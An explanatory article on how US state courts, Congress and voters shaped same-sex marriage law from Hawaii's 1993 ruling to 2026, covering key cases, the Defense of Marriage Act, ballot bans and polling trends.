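# Courts, referendums and majority opposition on the road to same-sex marriage

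## What was in dispute, who could decide it, and where majorities stood

Same-sex marriage is civil marriage between two people of the same sex. In the United States it became a serious legal prospect in 1993, when the Supreme Court of Hawaii told the state to justify refusing marriage licences to three same-sex couples. It became available in every state in 2015, when the US Supreme Court decided *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Between those rulings, several state courts ruled for same-sex couples while most Americans opposed same-sex marriage, and voters in about thirty states adopted constitutional bans, which limited marriage to a man and a woman or let the legislature do so. Ireland legalised same-sex marriage by referendum in May 2015. Scholars and activists still disagree about whether the American courts sped up or delayed the change.

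### What marriage confers

Civil marriage is a status that a government grants by licence. Religious bodies keep their own rules about whom they will marry, which the lawsuits did not affect. Civil marriage matters because many other laws refer to it. In *Crossing the Threshold* (1994), Evan Wolfson, a lawyer for the Hawaii couples, quotes the Hawaii court's list of fourteen consequences of marriage under state law. They include inheritance, tax advantages, child custody and support after divorce, the confidentiality of what spouses tell each other, and the right to sue over a spouse's wrongful death.

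Federal law adds far more. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, counted 1,138 federal statutory provisions in which marital status was a factor as of the end of 2003, in its letter *Defense of Marriage Act* (2004). The Star Tribune singled out those that matter most to ordinary couples: joint income tax returns, a late spouse's Social Security benefits, visas for foreign spouses and deferral of estate tax. Some of the 1,138 provisions are burdens. Marriage can raise a couple's tax bill, and one of GAO's thirteen categories covers financial disclosure and conflicts of interest.

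A civil union is a legal status with most or all of the state-law rights of marriage but not the name. Vermont's legislature created the first in 2000, after a ruling by the state's supreme court. Civil unions carried no federal marriage rights, but neither did same-sex marriages until 2013, when the US Supreme Court struck down the part of the federal Defense of Marriage Act of 1996 that limited federal recognition to marriages between a man and a woman. Until then, the two statuses differed mainly in name within a state that offered one of them.

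### Why couples sought it, and who objected

Sharon Kowalski and Karen Thompson had exchanged vows and rings, but when Kowalski was severely injured in a car accident in the 1980s, Thompson could for a long time neither see her nor take part in decisions about her treatment. Tom Stoddard, who ran the gay legal organisation Lambda Legal, used the case in a 1988 newspaper article arguing for same-sex marriage. His husband, Walter Rieman, recalls in *Tom Stoddard, Marriage Equality, and the Stoddard Fellowships* (2016) that Stoddard argued on grounds of both practicality and equality, and thought marriage was the fullest test of other people's commitment to equal treatment.

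Paula Ettelbrick, Stoddard's colleague at Lambda, disagreed with him, and in 1989 the two published opposing essays in the quarterly *Out/Look*. Stoddard conceded that marriage in its traditional form had been oppressive, especially to women, and doubted that he would ever want to marry (he later did). Ettelbrick objected that "marriage defines certain relationships as more valid than all others" (quoted in Bronski, *wedding bell blues*). Her view had changed little by 2004, when she told an interviewer that marriage was one of many family forms the law should accept and not a crowning achievement (Ettelbrick and Shapiro, *Are We on the Path to Liberation Now*).

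The law professor Nancy Polikoff made a similar argument in 1993, adding that a campaign for marriage would push activists into conservative rhetoric and might hinder fairer access to benefits such as health care, which many Americans get through a spouse. Wolfson answered partly with surveys. In a 1994 poll of gay men by the magazine *The Advocate*, 59 percent said they would want to marry a man if the law allowed it, 26 percent said maybe and 15 percent said no. A *Newsweek* poll found that 60 percent of lesbians called marriage rights very important, compared with 39 percent of gay men, which is a difficulty for an objection based so heavily on feminism. Magazine polls are only a rough guide, but these suggest that the activists were more divided than the people they spoke for.

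The division affected what the movement pursued. Stoddard wrote in 1989 that, as far as he could tell, no gay organisation of any size had made the right to marry one of its goals. The lawsuit that opened the contest, filed in Hawaii in 1991 by three couples with a private lawyer, Dan Foley, was not the movement's chosen strategy, and both Lambda and the American Civil Liberties Union declined to join. Thomas Keck, in *Beyond Backlash* (2009), attributes their refusal partly to ideology and partly to a judgement that the goal was out of reach.

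Opponents outside the movement had a different idea of what marriage is for. Hawaii's lawyers argued that the state had a compelling interest in fostering procreation, that a child does best with its biological parents in one household, and that licences for same-sex couples would convey public approval of homosexuality. Wolfson replied that no state makes having children a condition of a marriage licence, and that marriage is now primarily a commitment between two people. The House Judiciary Committee, reporting in favour of the Defense of Marriage Act, said the bill was meant to defend traditional heterosexual marriage and to protect each state's right to set its own policy. The second aim concerns who should decide, so it can appeal to people on either side of the dispute over same-sex marriage itself.

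### Who could decide, and who could overrule whom

Marriage in the United States is mostly a matter of state law. A state legislature writes the marriage statute. The governor can veto it, and the legislature can override the veto with a large enough majority. In some states voters can then repeal the statute by referendum, as Maine voters did in 2009.

A state's highest court can strike down a marriage statute that conflicts with the state constitution. The legislature cannot reverse that ruling with an ordinary statute, and the US Supreme Court will not review the ruling if it rests on state law alone. This made state courts attractive to same-sex couples, because federal courts seemed closed to their claims. In 1972 the US Supreme Court had dismissed a Minnesota couple's appeal, *Baker v. Nelson*, on the ground that it raised no substantial federal question.

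An amendment to the state constitution can reverse a state high court's ruling. Every state except Delaware requires voters to approve amendments. They vote on a ballot measure, which is either an initiative (placed on the ballot by petition) or a referred measure (placed there by the legislature). Some states let a petition put an amendment to voters within months, while others require repeated votes in the legislature first. Voters can also reverse their own decisions. Virginia voters adopted a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage in 2006, and in November 2026 they approved an amendment enshrining same-sex marriage, according to WTVR's *Virginia same-sex marriage constitutional amendment passes, AP projects* (2026) and WHRO's *Virginia voters sign off on all 3 constitutional amendments* (2026). In many states voters can also remove judges, but the judges' rulings stay in force.

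Congress does not issue marriage licences. Its main power over marriage is to define it for federal purposes, which it did in the 1996 Act. The Act also provided that no state had to recognise a same-sex marriage from another state.

The US Constitution outranks all of these, even a state constitutional amendment passed by a landslide of voters. The clearest early example in gay rights law is *Romer v. Evans* (1996), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a clause in Colorado's constitution, adopted by ballot measure, that barred laws protecting gay people from discrimination. Keck notes that Colorado's legislature passed such protections a decade later. Lower federal courts can also strike down such clauses within their territory, subject to appeal. Only a later decision of the Court or a federal amendment can undo a constitutional ruling by the US Supreme Court, and an amendment needs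 two-thirds of both houses of Congress and ratification by three-quarters of the states.

In California, the legislature, the governor, the courts and the voters all acted on same-sex marriage between 2005 and 2013. The legislature passed bills to allow it in 2005 and 2007, and the governor vetoed both. The state supreme court ruled in May 2008 that same-sex couples could marry. Voters overrode the court that November by passing Proposition 8, an amendment to the state constitution. A federal judge struck the amendment down in 2010, and the judgment took effect in 2013, when the US Supreme Court held that the measure's sponsors had no standing to appeal.

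### The counter-majoritarian difficulty

The legal scholar Alexander Bickel coined the phrase "counter-majoritarian difficulty" in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). When judges hold a law unconstitutional, they override the elected representatives of people now living, and those people cannot easily vote the judges out or reverse the decision. Bickel did not conclude that judges should stop, but he thought that anyone who defends this power in a democracy should explain why judges should have it. The difficulty is sharper when judges strike down something that voters enacted themselves, and milder in the many states where judges face elections. It can arise even when the public agrees with a ruling, since a statute or a ban may have outlived the majority that passed it. In a narrower sense, which polls can test, a ruling is counter-majoritarian if it went against what most people in the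 court's jurisdiction wanted at the time.

### National opinion, 1988 to 2026

The longest record comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), an academic survey of American adults. In 1988 interviewers asked whether people agreed that "homosexual couples should have the right to marry one another." Tom W. Smith's *Public Attitudes toward Homosexuality* (2011) reports that 10.7 percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed and another 44 percent disagreed strongly. Michael Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* puts agreement at 11.6 percent because it excludes people with no opinion. Interviewers did not ask the question again until 2004. From 2006 to 2018 they mistakenly left out the word "should", which made it closer to a question about what the law was than what it ought to be. Rosenfeld's *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (2023) recalculates the trend using only the original wording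 and finds that agreement rose by 1.67 percentage points a year, compared with an average of 0.34 for 504 attitudes in the survey.

Gallup (2026) has asked since 1996 whether the law should treat same-sex marriages as valid and give them "the same rights as traditional marriages." The early polls referred to "marriages between homosexuals" and the later ones to "marriages between same-sex couples." That change probably mattered little, since Gallup tried each wording on half its sample in 2006 and got 39 and 42 percent support. Question order may have mattered more. In May 2004, 42 percent said yes after other questions about gay rights, compared with 33 percent in March and 32 percent in July, when those questions did not come first. Comparing the two kinds of poll could therefore show a ten-point swing even if opinion had not changed, a particular problem for 2004 because people have looked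 closely for swings in that year.

The figures below are percentages in favour. The Gallup figures come from the polls that asked about gay rights first, and those from 2004 on are from polls taken in May.

| Year | General Social Survey | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 11–12 | – |
| 1996 | – | 27 |
| 1999 | – | 35 |
| 2004 | 30 | 42 |
| 2006 | 35 | 42 |
| 2008 | 39 | 40 |
| 2010 | 46 | 44 |
| 2011 | – | 53 |
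| 2012 | 48 | 50 |
| 2014 | 56 | 55 |
| 2015 | – | 60 |
| 2016 | 59 | 61 |
| 2018 | 68 | 67 |
| 2021 | 64 | 70 |
| 2022 | 68 | 71 |
| 2023 | – | 71 |
| 2024 | – | 69 |
| 2025 | – | 68 |
| 2026 | – | 65 |

The first majority in this Gallup series came in May 2011, but by that December the public was split 48 to 48, and support has stayed above half only since late 2012. The GSS had its first majority in 2014, according to AP-NORC's *Same-Sex Marriage and Gay Rights*. The recent fall from 71 to 65 percent is small for polls with a margin of error of about four points each, but three successive declines make it harder to dismiss.

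Support also differs widely by party. Among Republicans it peaked at 55 percent in 2021 and 2022 and had dropped to 41 percent in Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025). In May 2026 it was 37 percent, against 87 percent among Democrats. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*, attribute most of the national decline to Republicans and describe independents as largely stable. Republican support did fall the most over four years. In the last year, though, support fell more among independents, from 76 to 67 percent, than among Republicans. Each poll includes only a few hundred independents, so it is too early to know whether that drop is real. Support also varies by age: in 2026, 78 percent of adults under 35 were in favour, compared with 52 percent of those aged 55 and over.

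Opposition on this scale still leads to political efforts to end same-sex marriage. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux report that lawmakers in at least eleven states had recently introduced measures calling for a ban, most of which did not advance, and that Idaho's House passed a resolution asking the US Supreme Court to overturn *Obergefell*. In 2025 the Court declined to hear an appeal seeking the same thing. By then more than 800,000 same-sex couples were married.

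### Main rulings and votes

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1972 | US Supreme Court dismisses *Baker v. Nelson* |
| 5 May 1993 | Hawaii Supreme Court requires the state to justify its restriction (*Baehr v. Lewin*) |
| 21 September 1996 | President Clinton signs the Defense of Marriage Act |
| 3 November 1998 | Voters in Hawaii and Alaska approve constitutional bans |
| 20 December 1999 | Vermont Supreme Court orders equal benefits for same-sex couples (*Baker v. State*) |
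| 18 November 2003 | Massachusetts high court rules for same-sex marriage (*Goodridge*) |
| 2 November 2004 | Voters in eleven states approve constitutional bans |
| 7 November 2006 | Voters in seven states approve constitutional bans; Arizona voters reject one |
| 15 May 2008 | California Supreme Court rules for same-sex marriage |
| 10 October 2008 | Connecticut Supreme Court rules for same-sex marriage |
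| 4 November 2008 | Voters in California, Arizona and Florida approve constitutional bans |
| 3 April 2009 | Iowa Supreme Court rules for same-sex marriage (*Varnum v. Brien*) |
| 7 April 2009 | Vermont legislature enacts same-sex marriage over the governor's veto |
| 3 November 2009 | Maine voters repeal the state's same-sex marriage law |
| 4 August 2010 | Federal judge strikes down California's Proposition 8 |
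| 2 November 2010 | Iowa voters remove three supreme court justices |
| 24 June 2011 | New York enacts same-sex marriage by statute |
| 8 May 2012 | North Carolina voters approve a constitutional ban |
| 6 November 2012 | Voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington approve same-sex marriage; Minnesota voters reject a constitutional ban |
| 26 June 2013 | US Supreme Court strikes down part of the Defense of Marriage Act (*United States v. Windsor*) |
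| 6 October 2014 | US Supreme Court lets appeals court rulings against state bans stand |
| 6 November 2014 | Federal appeals court upholds bans in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
| 22 May 2015 | Irish voters approve same-sex marriage |
| 26 June 2015 | US Supreme Court rules for same-sex marriage nationwide (*Obergefell v. Hodges*) |
| 3 November 2020 | Nevada voters replace their constitutional ban |
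| 13 December 2022 | President Biden signs the Respect for Marriage Act, repealing the Defense of Marriage Act |
| 5 November 2024 | Voters in California, Colorado and Hawaii remove their constitutional bans |
| 3 November 2026 | Virginia voters approve an amendment enshrining same-sex marriage |

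## State court rulings from Hawaii to Iowa and how governments answered them

### Hawaii: *Baehr v. Lewin*

On 17 December 1990 three couples asked Hawaii's health department for marriage licences: Ninia Baehr and Genora Dancel, Tammy Rodrigues and Antoinette Pregil, and Pat Lagon and Joseph Melillo. The department refused solely because they were same-sex couples. They sued in May 1991, and a trial judge dismissed the case that October without hearing evidence. The Hawaii Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in *Baehr v. Lewin* (1993).

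The couples lost their first argument, that the state constitution's privacy clause gave them a right to marry. Justice Steven Levinson, writing for himself and Acting Chief Justice Ronald Moon, noted that in the federal cases the right to marry had always concerned a man and a woman. He concluded that a right to same-sex marriage was not "so rooted in the traditions and collective conscience of our people" as to be fundamental.

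The plaintiffs did better with the equal protection clause. Hawaii's version expressly forbids discrimination in the exercise of civil rights because of race, religion, sex or ancestry, whereas the federal clause names no categories. A woman in Hawaii could get a licence to marry a man but not a woman, so in Levinson's view the state was deciding who could marry by the applicants' sex. Their sexual orientation was irrelevant, since the complaint had not mentioned it and the statute would also have stopped two heterosexual men from marrying.

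The state replied that it was not discriminating, because marriage by definition joins a man and a woman. Levinson called this circular and compared it with the reasoning of the Virginia courts in *Loving v. Virginia*, the 1967 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage. Judge Walter Heen, dissenting, argued that the statute treated the sexes alike, since neither men nor women could marry someone of their own sex. Levinson answered that Virginia had made a similar argument about race, saying its law punished the white and the black spouse equally, and that the US Supreme Court had rejected it. Heen thought the comparison failed, because the couple in *Loving* were a man and a woman, and because the sex discrimination cases Levinson cited all involved rules that treated one sex worse than the other.

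Because Levinson had found a sex classification, he applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts use. It requires the state to show a compelling reason for a law and a close fit between the law and that reason. Federal courts use a milder test for sex discrimination. But when three US Supreme Court justices declined to adopt strict scrutiny for it in 1973, one reason was that the states were then debating an Equal Rights Amendment to the federal constitution. That amendment failed, but Hawaii had its own, and Levinson inferred from it that strict scrutiny should apply.

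Only Moon joined Levinson's opinion. James Burns, an appeals judge filling in for a justice who had stepped aside, agreed that the case needed a trial but thought the outcome depended on whether sexual orientation is "biologically fated". If it was, he thought, the ban on sex discrimination probably covered it. Heen dissented, and a retired justice whose temporary appointment ended before the decision would have joined him. When the state asked for clarification, the Hawaii Supreme Court repeated on 27 May 1993 that the state bore the burden under strict scrutiny. Burns wrote separately that a majority had so far agreed only that there were facts to try.

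Hawaii's legislature responded before any trial took place. In June 1994 the governor signed a law defining marriage as a union of a man and a woman. In the law's text, the legislature accused the court of encroaching on its power to make law, according to an editor's note to the article *Baehr v. Lewin* in the *National Journal of Sexual Orientation Law*. The legislature also directed a commission to study which benefits of marriage same-sex couples lacked and whether to extend them. The commission's *Report of the Commission on Sexual Orientation and the Law* (1995) recommended opening marriage to same-sex couples and creating a domestic partnership law. The legislature did neither, and in 1997 it created "reciprocal beneficiaries", a status with fewer rights than marriage, for pairs of adults who could not legally marry each other, including blood relatives.

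### The trial and the dismissal

The trial opened on 10 September 1996 before Judge Kevin Chang. The Hawaii First Circuit Court's *Baehr v. Miike* (1996) lists five interests that the state called compelling: the welfare of children, procreation within marriage, recognition of Hawaii marriages elsewhere, public money and civil liberties. The state focused mostly on the argument about children.

The state's own witnesses weakened that argument. Kyle Pruett, a psychiatrist, testified that most children are more likely to reach their best development with their own mother and father, and that same-sex parents provide a "more burdened" setting. But he also agreed that gay and lesbian parents were doing a good job, and that the quality of a parent's care could outweigh the burdens. David Eggebeen, a sociologist, compared same-sex couples with children to stepfamilies, in which children face higher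 risks of poor outcomes. He conceded, however, that the children of same-sex couples would gain if their families had the legal benefits of marriage, and said that the state should not stop people from marrying because they cannot have children. Richard Williams, a psychologist, criticised nine studies of gay and lesbian parents, partly because the families in them were not a representative sample.

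Chang accepted part of the state's case, finding that an intact family with a mother and father is a less burdened environment for a child and that each parent makes a distinct contribution. But he also found that the quality of the parenting mattered most, and that the state had shown no causal link between allowing same-sex marriage and harm to children. The state presented almost no evidence on recognition by other states, apart from asking the judge to take note of the new Defense of Marriage Act, and its evidence on public money did not show how same-sex marriage would raise costs.

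Chang described the evidence about traditional marriage as too meagre for a thoughtful decision on how same-sex marriage would affect the institution. Because strict scrutiny put the burden of proof on the state, that gap counted against it. The finding about mothers and fathers might have been enough to save the statute under the rational basis test, which courts apply to most laws and which requires only that a law reasonably serve a legitimate aim.

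On 3 December 1996 Chang ordered the state to stop refusing licences to same-sex couples. He suspended the order the next day because couples who married at once would be in an untenable legal position if a higher court reversed him, and no couple married under it. In November 1998 Hawaii voters approved a constitutional amendment giving the legislature power to limit marriage to opposite-sex couples. In December 1999 the Hawaii Supreme Court reversed Chang's judgment in *Baehr v. Miike* (1999), ruling that the amendment had disposed of the couples' claim.

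### The Defense of Marriage Act

Other states might have had to recognise same-sex marriages performed in Hawaii. The Full Faith and Credit Clause of the US Constitution requires each state to honour the "public acts, records, and judicial proceedings" of every other state. If the clause covered marriages, a couple from Ohio could marry in Honolulu and demand recognition at home, even if Ohio's legislature or voters objected.

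The Full Faith and Credit Clause probably did not require states to recognise same-sex marriages performed elsewhere. Courts had long applied it strictly to other states' court judgments but less strictly to their laws. States usually recognised a marriage that was valid where the couple wed, but they could refuse if it offended a strong public policy of their own, as some had done with marriages between close relatives. Still, no court had settled the question for same-sex marriage, and few legislators wanted to wait. Utah passed a law against recognition in 1995, and many other states followed.

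Congress acted while the Hawaii case was still awaiting trial. The Defense of Marriage Act had two operative sections:

- Section 2 provided that no state, territory or tribe had to give effect to another's laws, records or court proceedings treating a same-sex relationship as a marriage, or to any right or claim arising from such a relationship.
- Section 3 defined "marriage", in every federal statute and regulation, as a legal union between one man and one woman as husband and wife, and "spouse" as a person of the opposite sex who is a husband or a wife.

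Section 2 of the Defense of Marriage Act left states free to recognise same-sex marriages. Section 3 barred federal recognition of those marriages, although federal law had usually accepted each state's decision about who was married. Section 3 was therefore the larger change, but it had no practical effect until a state allowed same-sex couples to marry.

The House of Representatives passed the bill by 342 votes to 67 on 12 July 1996, and the Senate passed it by 85 to 14 on 10 September, the day the Hawaii trial began. Only one Republican across both chambers voted against it. Democrats voted for it by 118 to 65 in the House and 32 to 14 in the Senate.

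The House Judiciary Committee called the bill a response to "a very particular development in the State of Hawaii." The committee's aims were to defend traditional marriage, protect the right of states to decide for themselves, uphold traditional ideas of morality, and save public money that would otherwise go to benefits for same-sex spouses. Opponents replied that no state yet allowed same-sex marriage, that states could already refuse recognition, and that Republicans had brought up the bill to use in an election year. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, argued that section 2 also exceeded Congress's power. The Full Faith and Credit Clause lets Congress prescribe the effect of one state's acts in another, and Tribe read this as a power to enforce states' duty to honor each other's acts, not to excuse them from it. President Clinton signed the bill on 21 September, saying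 that he had long opposed government recognition of same-sex marriage.

### Alaska and Vermont

A second state court reached a similar point in February 1998, when Judge Peter Michalski of Alaska's trial court ruled for Jay Brause and Gene Dugan in *Brause v. Bureau of Vital Statistics*. The state had refused the couple a marriage licence. Alaska's constitution, like Hawaii's, expressly protects privacy. The judges reached different outcomes largely because Michalski described the right more broadly. Levinson had asked whether same-sex marriage was rooted in tradition and found that it was not, while Michalski found that people had a fundamental right to choose their life partner, even if the choice was unusual. He ordered the state to show a compelling interest, but voters adopted a constitutional ban that November, before any trial.

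The Vermont case ended in a new law. Town clerks had refused marriage licences to three couples who had been together for between four and twenty-five years. Two of the couples had raised children. Their lawyers relied on the Common Benefits Clause of the 1777 state constitution, under which government exists for the common benefit of the people and not for the advantage of "any single person, family, or set of persons". The trial court upheld the marriage laws, reasoning that they promoted a link between procreation and child rearing.

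The Vermont Supreme Court decided *Baker v. State* on 20 December 1999. Chief Justice Jeffrey Amestoy first rejected a claim that existing statutes already allowed same-sex couples to marry, then turned to the state constitution. Vermont's judges ask whether an exclusion bears a just and reasonable relation to the state's goals, rather than applying the fixed levels of scrutiny that federal courts use. In 1982 they had used this test to strike down a Sunday closing law that treated large and small shops differently. The exclusion of same-sex couples from marriage also failed the test. Many opposite-sex couples marry without intending to have children, many same-sex couples raise children, and Vermont law allowed same-sex couples to adopt. Amestoy reasoned that if marriage laws exist to give children security, they should not leave out the children of same-sex couples.

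All five justices agreed that Vermont had to give same-sex couples the benefits and protections of marriage, but they disagreed about the remedy. The majority let the legislature choose between marriage and an equivalent status under another name, and kept the old law in force in the meantime. Amestoy warned that a sudden change in the marriage laws could be disruptive. Justice Denise Johnson, dissenting on this point, would have ordered the state to issue marriage licences. She argued that a court that finds a civil rights violation should remedy it rather than send the plaintiffs into a political contest.

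Vermont's legislature chose civil unions. The House passed the final bill 79 to 68, Governor Howard Dean signed it on 26 April 2000, and the first couples entered civil unions on 1 July. Couples had to go to family court to end a civil union, as spouses do to end a marriage. The law also defined marriage, for the first time in a Vermont statute, as the union of one man and one woman.

### Massachusetts: *Goodridge*

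Seven couples sued in Massachusetts in April 2001 and lost before a trial judge. Their appeal skipped the intermediate appeals court and went to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court. Its ruling in *Goodridge v. Department of Public Health* (2003) was the first decision by a state's highest court in favour of same-sex marriage, as Brown (2016) notes in *Goodridge v. Department of Human Health*.

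Chief Justice Margaret Marshall relied on the guarantees of liberty and equality in the state constitution. The couples had asked for strict scrutiny, but Marshall found that the exclusion failed even the rational basis test. The state offered three reasons:

- **Procreation.** Massachusetts did not require couples to be fertile or to intend to have children, and people on their deathbeds could marry.
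- **Child rearing.** The state wanted children to grow up with a mother and a father. Marshall answered that excluding same-sex couples would not make more opposite-sex couples marry and raise children, and would deny benefits to children whom same-sex couples were already raising.
- **Public and private money.** The state argued that same-sex couples were less financially dependent on each other. Many had dependants, Marshall replied, and the state did not ask opposite-sex couples to prove financial need.

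The vote was four to three. Justice John Greaney, who cast the fourth vote, would have relied on sex discrimination, as Levinson had in Hawaii. The three dissenters each wrote an opinion. Francis Spina argued that the change belonged to the legislature. Martha Sosman thought legislators could reasonably wait for better evidence on how children fare with same-sex parents. Robert Cordy found it rational to link marriage to the fact that sex between men and women commonly produces children. These objections are stronger under the rational basis test than under strict scrutiny, because the rational basis test lets a legislature act on a plausible belief without proving it.

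As a remedy, the majority redefined civil marriage in Massachusetts as the voluntary union of two persons as spouses, to the exclusion of all others. It then delayed its judgment for 180 days so that the legislature could act as it thought appropriate. Some legislators thought this allowed them to follow Vermont, and drafted a bill for civil unions with every state-law benefit of marriage. Massachusetts lets its legislature ask the justices for advice on a pending bill, and the Senate did so, citing "grave doubt" that the bill was constitutional. Windy City Times' *Massachusetts Marriage Ruling at Legislature's Request* (2004) reprinted the justices' reply.

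By February 2004 the dispute had narrowed to whether the word "marriage" was itself a benefit of marriage. The same four justices advised that month that civil unions would not be enough. They reasoned that if the benefits were identical, the only purpose of a separate name was to mark same-sex couples as different, which gave them second-class status. Sosman disagreed. She thought the legislature had a rational reason to use two terms, because federal law and most other states would treat the two kinds of couple differently whatever Massachusetts did.

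Same-sex couples in Massachusetts received their first marriage licences on 17 May 2004, when the 180-day stay of the *Goodridge* ruling ended. Officials in Cambridge opened city hall at midnight to start taking applications. Governor Mitt Romney, who opposed the ruling, told clerks to apply a 1913 law that barred out-of-state couples from marrying in Massachusetts if their marriage would be void at home. Until the legislature repealed it in 2008, the law kept most non-residents from marrying there and then seeking recognition in their own states. Attempts to reverse *Goodridge* by constitutional amendment failed.

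### Iowa: *Varnum v. Brien*

In 2006, however, the high courts of New York and Washington upheld laws limiting marriage to opposite-sex couples, and Maryland's did the same in 2007. New York's judges applied the rational basis test and concluded that the legislature could reasonably limit marriage to opposite-sex couples because their relationships can produce children by accident.

In *Varnum v. Brien* (2009), the Iowa Supreme Court became the first high court in the Midwest to rule for same-sex marriage. Six couples had sued after the Polk County recorder refused them licences under a 1998 statute that limited marriage to a male and a female. They included teachers, a nurse and a church organist, and some were raising children. A trial judge ruled for them in 2007, and the Supreme Court affirmed that judgment in an opinion by Justice Mark Cady that all seven justices joined.

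The Iowa clause forbids the legislature to grant privileges to one class of citizens that do not belong equally to all "upon the same terms". The judges held that the statute discriminated by sexual orientation, not by sex, as the Hawaii theory had it. The county pointed out that the statute did not mention orientation and that a gay man was free to marry a woman. Cady answered that for gay and lesbian people a right to marry only someone of the opposite sex "is no right at all". This reasoning fits how most people understood the dispute better than the sex discrimination argument does, but it required the court to show that laws classifying people by orientation deserve close scrutiny. The court considered factors that the US Supreme Court had used for other groups, including a history of discrimination and whether the trait affects a person's ability to contribute to society. It settled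 on intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must substantially advance an important aim.

The county's main arguments again concerned children. Cady did not deny that their welfare was an important aim, but he found that the law fit it poorly. Iowa let child abusers and violent felons marry. Many same-sex couples had no children, and those who did could go on raising them without marrying, so the statute did little to increase the number of children living with a mother and father. The exclusion could promote procreation only if it led gay people to form opposite-sex marriages, which he thought implausible. The county also argued that the exclusion saved public money, but Cady replied that barring second marriages would save more. He conceded that legislatures can usually tackle a problem one step at a time, but held that a law with so loose a fit could not survive heightened scrutiny. The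 result therefore depended heavily on the earlier choice of that test.

Cady then addressed religious opposition to same-sex marriage, which the county had not raised as an argument. He wrote that religious belief probably motivated most opponents, but that the state could not adopt one religious view of marriage over another, and that churches would remain free to define marriage for themselves. A footnote in the opinion reports a 2008 *Des Moines Register* poll in which 28 percent of respondents supported same-sex marriage, 30 percent preferred civil unions and 32 percent opposed both. Cady held that popular support could not save an unconstitutional statute, but added that Iowans kept the power to amend their constitution. Two successive legislatures had to approve an amendment before a popular vote, and the Democratic leader of the Iowa Senate refused to bring one to the floor. Couples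 began receiving marriage licences on 27 April 2009.

### Ordering marriage or leaving a choice

The courts that ruled for same-sex couples varied in the remedies they ordered. The table adds three high court rulings, from New Jersey, California and Connecticut, to those already described.

| State and year of ruling | What the court required | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 1993 and 1996 | A trial, then licences | No licences; case dismissed in 1999 |
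| Alaska, 1998 | Proof of a compelling interest | No trial; constitutional ban |
| Vermont, 1999 | Equal benefits; legislature to choose the form | Civil unions from July 2000 |
| Massachusetts, 2003 | Marriage, after 180 days | Licences from May 2004 |
| New Jersey, 2006 | Equal benefits within 180 days; legislature to choose the form | Civil unions from February 2007 |
| California, 2008 | Marriage | Licences from June until voters adopted a ban in November |
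| Connecticut, 2008 | Marriage | Licences from November 2008 |
| Iowa, 2009 | Marriage | Licences from April 2009 |

The remedy depended partly on what each court thought was wrong. The Vermont and New Jersey majorities held that the violation was the denial of marriage's benefits, which a legislature could provide under another name. The Massachusetts and Iowa majorities held that excluding same-sex couples from marriage was itself the violation, so a separate status would have repeated it. The Iowa Supreme Court said that a new distinction based on sexual orientation would be just as suspect as the old one. It also had less reason to consider civil unions, because the couples had asked only for marriage and the county had suggested no alternative.

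The legal question was narrowest in California and Connecticut. Both legislatures had already given same-sex couples nearly all the state-law rights of marriage, through domestic partnerships in California and civil unions in Connecticut, so the dispute was almost entirely about whether these unions had to be called marriages. Both courts ruled four to three for the couples.

When courts left the choice to legislators, elected representatives voted for the new status, as Heen had urged in Hawaii, though a court order required them to act. States could also stop short of marriage, which left couples at some disadvantage. A commission that New Jersey's legislature set up to review civil unions reported in 2008 that some employers and hospitals did not treat them as equal to marriage, often because they did not understand civil unions. The disadvantage grew after June 2013, when the federal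 government began to recognise same-sex marriages but generally not civil unions. That September a New Jersey trial judge held that civil unions no longer provided the equal benefits that the 2006 ruling required, and ordered the state to let same-sex couples marry.

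## Popular votes on marriage from 1998 to 2026

Hawaii and Alaska held the first statewide votes on same-sex marriage on 3 November 1998. Hawaii's Amendment 2 passed by 285,384 votes to 117,827, or 70.8 percent of valid votes. It gave the legislature "the power to reserve marriage to opposite-sex couples" but did not itself ban same-sex marriage. Hawaii already had a statute limiting marriage to a man and a woman, and the amendment prevented state courts from striking it down. In October 2013 the attorney general advised that the legislature could open marriage to same-sex couples, and it did so the next month with the amendment still in place. Some who voted for the amendment may have cared mostly about whether legislators or judges should decide, so the 70.8 percent is a loose measure of opposition to same-sex marriage.

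Alaska's amendment, which 68 percent of voters approved, defined marriage directly and so bound legislators as well as judges. Nebraska voters went further in 2000, when 70 percent approved a ban that also covered civil unions and domestic partnerships. Nevada voters approved a marriage amendment with 70 percent in 2000 and again with 67 percent in 2002, because the state requires two votes on amendments that come from petitions.

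### The bans of 2004 and after

Thirteen states adopted constitutional bans on same-sex marriage in 2004, the year after *Goodridge*. Most already banned it by statute, and an amendment protected the ban from a ruling like the one in Massachusetts.

| State | Date in 2004 | Percent for the ban | Who put it on the ballot | Also barred civil unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 3 August | 71 | Legislature | No |
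| Louisiana | 18 September | 78 | Legislature | Yes |
| Arkansas | 2 November | 75 | Petition | Yes |
| Georgia | 2 November | 76 | Legislature | Yes |
| Kentucky | 2 November | 75 | Legislature | Yes |
| Michigan | 2 November | 59 | Petition | Yes |
| Mississippi | 2 November | 86 | Legislature | No |
| Montana | 2 November | 67 | Petition | No |
| North Dakota | 2 November | 73 | Petition | Yes |
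| Ohio | 2 November | 62 | Petition | Yes |
| Oklahoma | 2 November | 76 | Legislature | Yes |
| Oregon | 2 November | 57 | Petition | No |
| Utah | 2 November | 66 | Legislature | Yes |

President Bush won re-election on 2 November, and scholars dispute whether the measures helped him.

Nine of the thirteen bans passed in 2004 put marriage and civil unions to voters in a single question. In the national exit poll that November, 25 percent of voters favoured marriage for same-sex couples, 35 percent favoured civil unions and 37 percent favoured no legal recognition. Voters in Ohio or Georgia who wanted civil unions but not marriage could not vote for that combination. The referendum results therefore show how many people accepted both prohibitions together, not how many wanted to rule out civil unions.

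The broader clauses also led to lawsuits about what they covered. Michigan's clause recognised only the union of one man and one woman as a "marriage or similar union for any purpose", and in 2008 the state's supreme court held that this stopped public employers from providing health insurance to their employees' same-sex partners. In Ohio, defendants argued that the ban prevented the state from applying its domestic violence law to unmarried couples, but the state's supreme court rejected that argument in 2007.

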